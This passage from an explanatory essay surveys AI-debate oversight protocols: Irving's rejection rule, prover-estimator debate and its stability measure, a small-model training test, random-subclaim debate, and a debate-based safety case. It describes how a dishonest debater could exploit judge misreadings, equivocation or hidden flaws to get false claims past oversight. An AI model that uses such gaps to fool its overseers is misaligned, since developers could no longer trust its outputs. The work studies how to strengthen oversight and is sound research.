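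Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give a reason to expect this kind of steering. They argue that when developers train AI systems on human approval, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Their paper is about AI systems that do research, and they don't measure the effect in debates.

Developers can at least see which leaf questions trained debaters ask, whereas they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. In both cases, they have to assume that the judge's error rate is low.

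Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions have no known correct answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that a team with more expertise and more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which provides some information about ε if μ is known, though knowing μ is hard. Another possible check for misreadings is to ask whoever wrote the question what they meant. A team of experts might miss the error if they all misread "recovered" in the same way.

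Irving also suggested basing ε on what is competitive. Developers would raise it until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. He said this option "isn't amazing". It gives the highest error rate the developers can guard against while the system still makes progress, and the judge's real error rate may be higher.

Dai also doubted that many true claims would survive. He imagined a judge who can say whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and a debate about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob can overwrite the judge's answers to all of them. The same could happen to the doctor. If questions about knee recovery make up 0.1% of μ, a 1% allowance lets Bob overwrite every answer the judge could give about it. Dai assumed that Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the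 main question, as Bob does in the version with Cliff. Applying the allowance only to questions that could come up in this debate would avoid the problem, but the developers would then need a separate limit on the judge's errors for each debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. It also limits how far a conclusion may depend on small errors in the claims beneath it, so it might seem to protect against misreadings too. The protocol works like this:

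1. Alice, the prover, answers the main question "yes" or "no". Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the question into subclaims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim, and Bob gives probabilities for its parts.
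4. If the new probabilities are inconsistent with the one Bob gave before, and Alice predicted the direction, she gains and he loses. If she got the direction wrong, she loses and he gains.
5. They repeat this, with larger rewards each time, until they reach a claim that a human can judge. The human's answer then takes the place of Bob's new estimate in the comparison.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can assign a 90% probability to each subclaim and 0% to all ten being true together. He is then certain that the argument fails, even though he hasn't found the flaw. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is only 10 percentage points too low and she gains little. If she hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, she can expect an error of only about one point.

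Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations to list, and the paper's limit on Bob's work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim. The protocol therefore suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

An honest Alice can also lose, if Bob spreads small errors over many subclaims and they add up to a large error in the conclusion. The protocol guarantees her a positive expected payoff only if she can answer all her subclaims and her argument is stable. To define stability, suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability δ of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a probability of ρ × δ of changing, for every δ and however the errors are related. A lower ρ means a sturdier argument. (An earlier version of the paper used a mistaken definition based on conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision corrects it.)

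| What the conclusion depends on | Lowest possible ρ |
|---|---|
| One particular subclaim | 1 |
| Two subclaims, both of which must be true | 2 |
| Ten subclaims, all of which must be true | 10 |
| A majority of studies, when two-thirds are in favour | 4 |

In the last row, a quarter of the favourable studies (one-sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion changes with probability 4 × 25% = 100%.

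Stability affects the protocol's usefulness but not its safety result. If the only argument for a true claim is unstable, Bob can make Alice lose, so the system rejects a correct answer. Even when a dishonest Alice uses an unstable argument, an honest Bob can keep her reward low on average using not much more computation than she does.

### An argument that turns on one reading

Under the formal definition, an argument that depends entirely on how the judge reads one word can be as stable as any other. If Alice's conclusion depends only on whether patients "recovered" in six weeks, it is exactly as likely to be wrong as that claim, so ρ is 1. A two-step equivocation, in which X is true and X implies Y, has a ρ of 2. Arguments with a high ρ are long ones in which every part has to hold.

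Stability limits how much small errors can grow, but a misreading can turn a "yes" into a "no". If the judge answers about healing when the question was about work, the probability of error on that question is 1, and a limit of ρ × 1 does not constrain the resulting error. Bob can express doubt earlier in the debate, for example by giving a claim with two equally likely readings a probability of 50%. But the last round compares his estimate with the judge's answer, so the protocol rewards him for predicting how she will read the word, regardless of what its writer meant.

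Stability helps more when a misreading affects one piece of evidence among many. If 66 of 99 studies favour surgery, the judge still finds a majority for it after misreading five of them, but not after misreading the same word in all 66. The definition of stability covers errors that occur together, since when ρ is 4, a 5% chance of misreading every study gives the conclusion at most a 20% chance of being wrong. But stability offers no protection if the judges actually share the misreading.

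Equivocation is even harder to fit into these models, because every leaf answer can be correct. Alice can use "recovered" to mean healed in one subclaim and back at work in another, and each judge can correctly answer the question she sees. A limit on the number of wrong answers therefore doesn't catch it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* warns that people who judge only leaf questions may not notice when a term's definition changes between subclaims, and that prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this. According to the sketch, cross-examination does prevent it, and the hope is that a future protocol can combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate.

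The July 2026 version of prover-estimator debate has one rule that resembles cross-examination. In the last round, Alice must supply the evidence for the final claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so all her answers at the bottom of the tree have to fit one consistent body of evidence. This stops her from changing a fact to suit the branch she is in, but it would stop her from changing a definition only if the definition were part of the evidence.

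### A training test with very small models

Guan and Hou tested whether language models could learn prover-estimator debate through reinforcement learning. Their main experiments used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for both roles, and they also tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote.

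Training ran for up to 100 rounds, and neither role clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover barely changed from the model it started as, which suggests it learned little of anything, including the exploitative strategies that Guan and Hou describe. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 rounds and showed no clear improvement either.

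In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next one had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the passage. Subclaims that stray from the main claim cause the same problem as misread ones, since a judge can answer the last question correctly without learning anything about the original. Guan and Hou note that their training didn't directly reward splitting claims well.

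The researchers don't think the results refute the protocol. The models were far weaker than current ones, the debates were shallow, and none of the questions contained a deliberately hidden flaw. The researchers also trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, while the protocol rewards it for beating the prover. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but experiments with models this small can't establish that.

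### Picking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that improves on the guarantees of prover-estimator debate for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If the split's ρ is above an agreed limit, she loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and Alice splits that one. A human judges the final subclaim, and Alice wins if the human's answer matches hers.

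Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support her claim, when most don't. She must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive, so if Bob checks one of them at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single lie could give her the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. For that split ρ is 50, so with a limit of 4 she would lose even if she were telling the truth.

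In this protocol, Bob needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which subclaim is false. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, rather than on average as in prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

The debate must be repeated to catch false answers reliably. If ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels, one debate catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1 in 64, and 293 debates raise this to at least 99%. This is far less work than checking all 970,299 leaf questions in a tree where every claim splits into 99. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask human judges questions and use their answers.

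However, their protocol treats the judge's answers as correct. Suppose Alice is honest and the judge misreads 1% of leaf questions, always to her disadvantage. If the errors are independent, she has only about a 5% chance of losing none of 293 debates. The organisers could allow a few losses, but a dishonest Alice might lose only 1.6% of her debates, and distinguishing that rate from 1% would take many more debates. If the judge misread 2% of the questions, Alice could lose more often when honest than when dishonest.

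Li and colleagues point to another 2026 paper, *How to Avoid Debate*, which covers computations that still give the right result when someone corrupts a small fraction of the judge's answers. This is closer to what is needed to tolerate misread questions. But the paper's approach doesn't make a computation robust, so someone would still have to find an argument that doesn't depend on just a few answers.

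### What the safety case assumes about people

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows where such results would fit into a developer's argument that an AI research agent is safe. One of its main assumptions is "good human input". This requires human judges, or models that imitate them, to reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions debates put to them, so a low error rate on ordinary questions wouldn't be sufficient.

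The sketch divides the assumption into two claims. People's systematic errors about reality must stay within some limit, and so must the imitating model's systematic errors about what people would say. Random errors should average out during training. Developers could test people in trial debates, comparing their judgements with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but good results might not carry over to other fields. Trials in mathematics may also understate misreadings, since mathematical terms usually have stricter definitions than "recovered". Where nobody has the answers, developers could at least check for known biases. The sketch leaves open how low the error rate has to be. According to the sketch, good human input will probably be one of the hardest parts of the argument. One suggestion is to let debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong, as Irving's rejection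 rule does.

Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the sketch, question whether a right answer will always be available. They say current oversight methods assume one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each subquestion. As a counterexample, they give the question of how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts could understand this question in the same way and still disagree, and then nobody could say which answers to count as errors. They think splitting a question is still useful if each subquestion is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often this holds in alignment research.

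The safety case is also meant to limit the harm from errors that remain after training. It applies only where causing serious harm would take many bad actions, and it assumes that each error is as harmful as possible. The agent works in an isolated data centre and sends out a research paper, which developers use only if it passes several debates. A false claim that depends on a phrase every judge misreads could still pass every debate.
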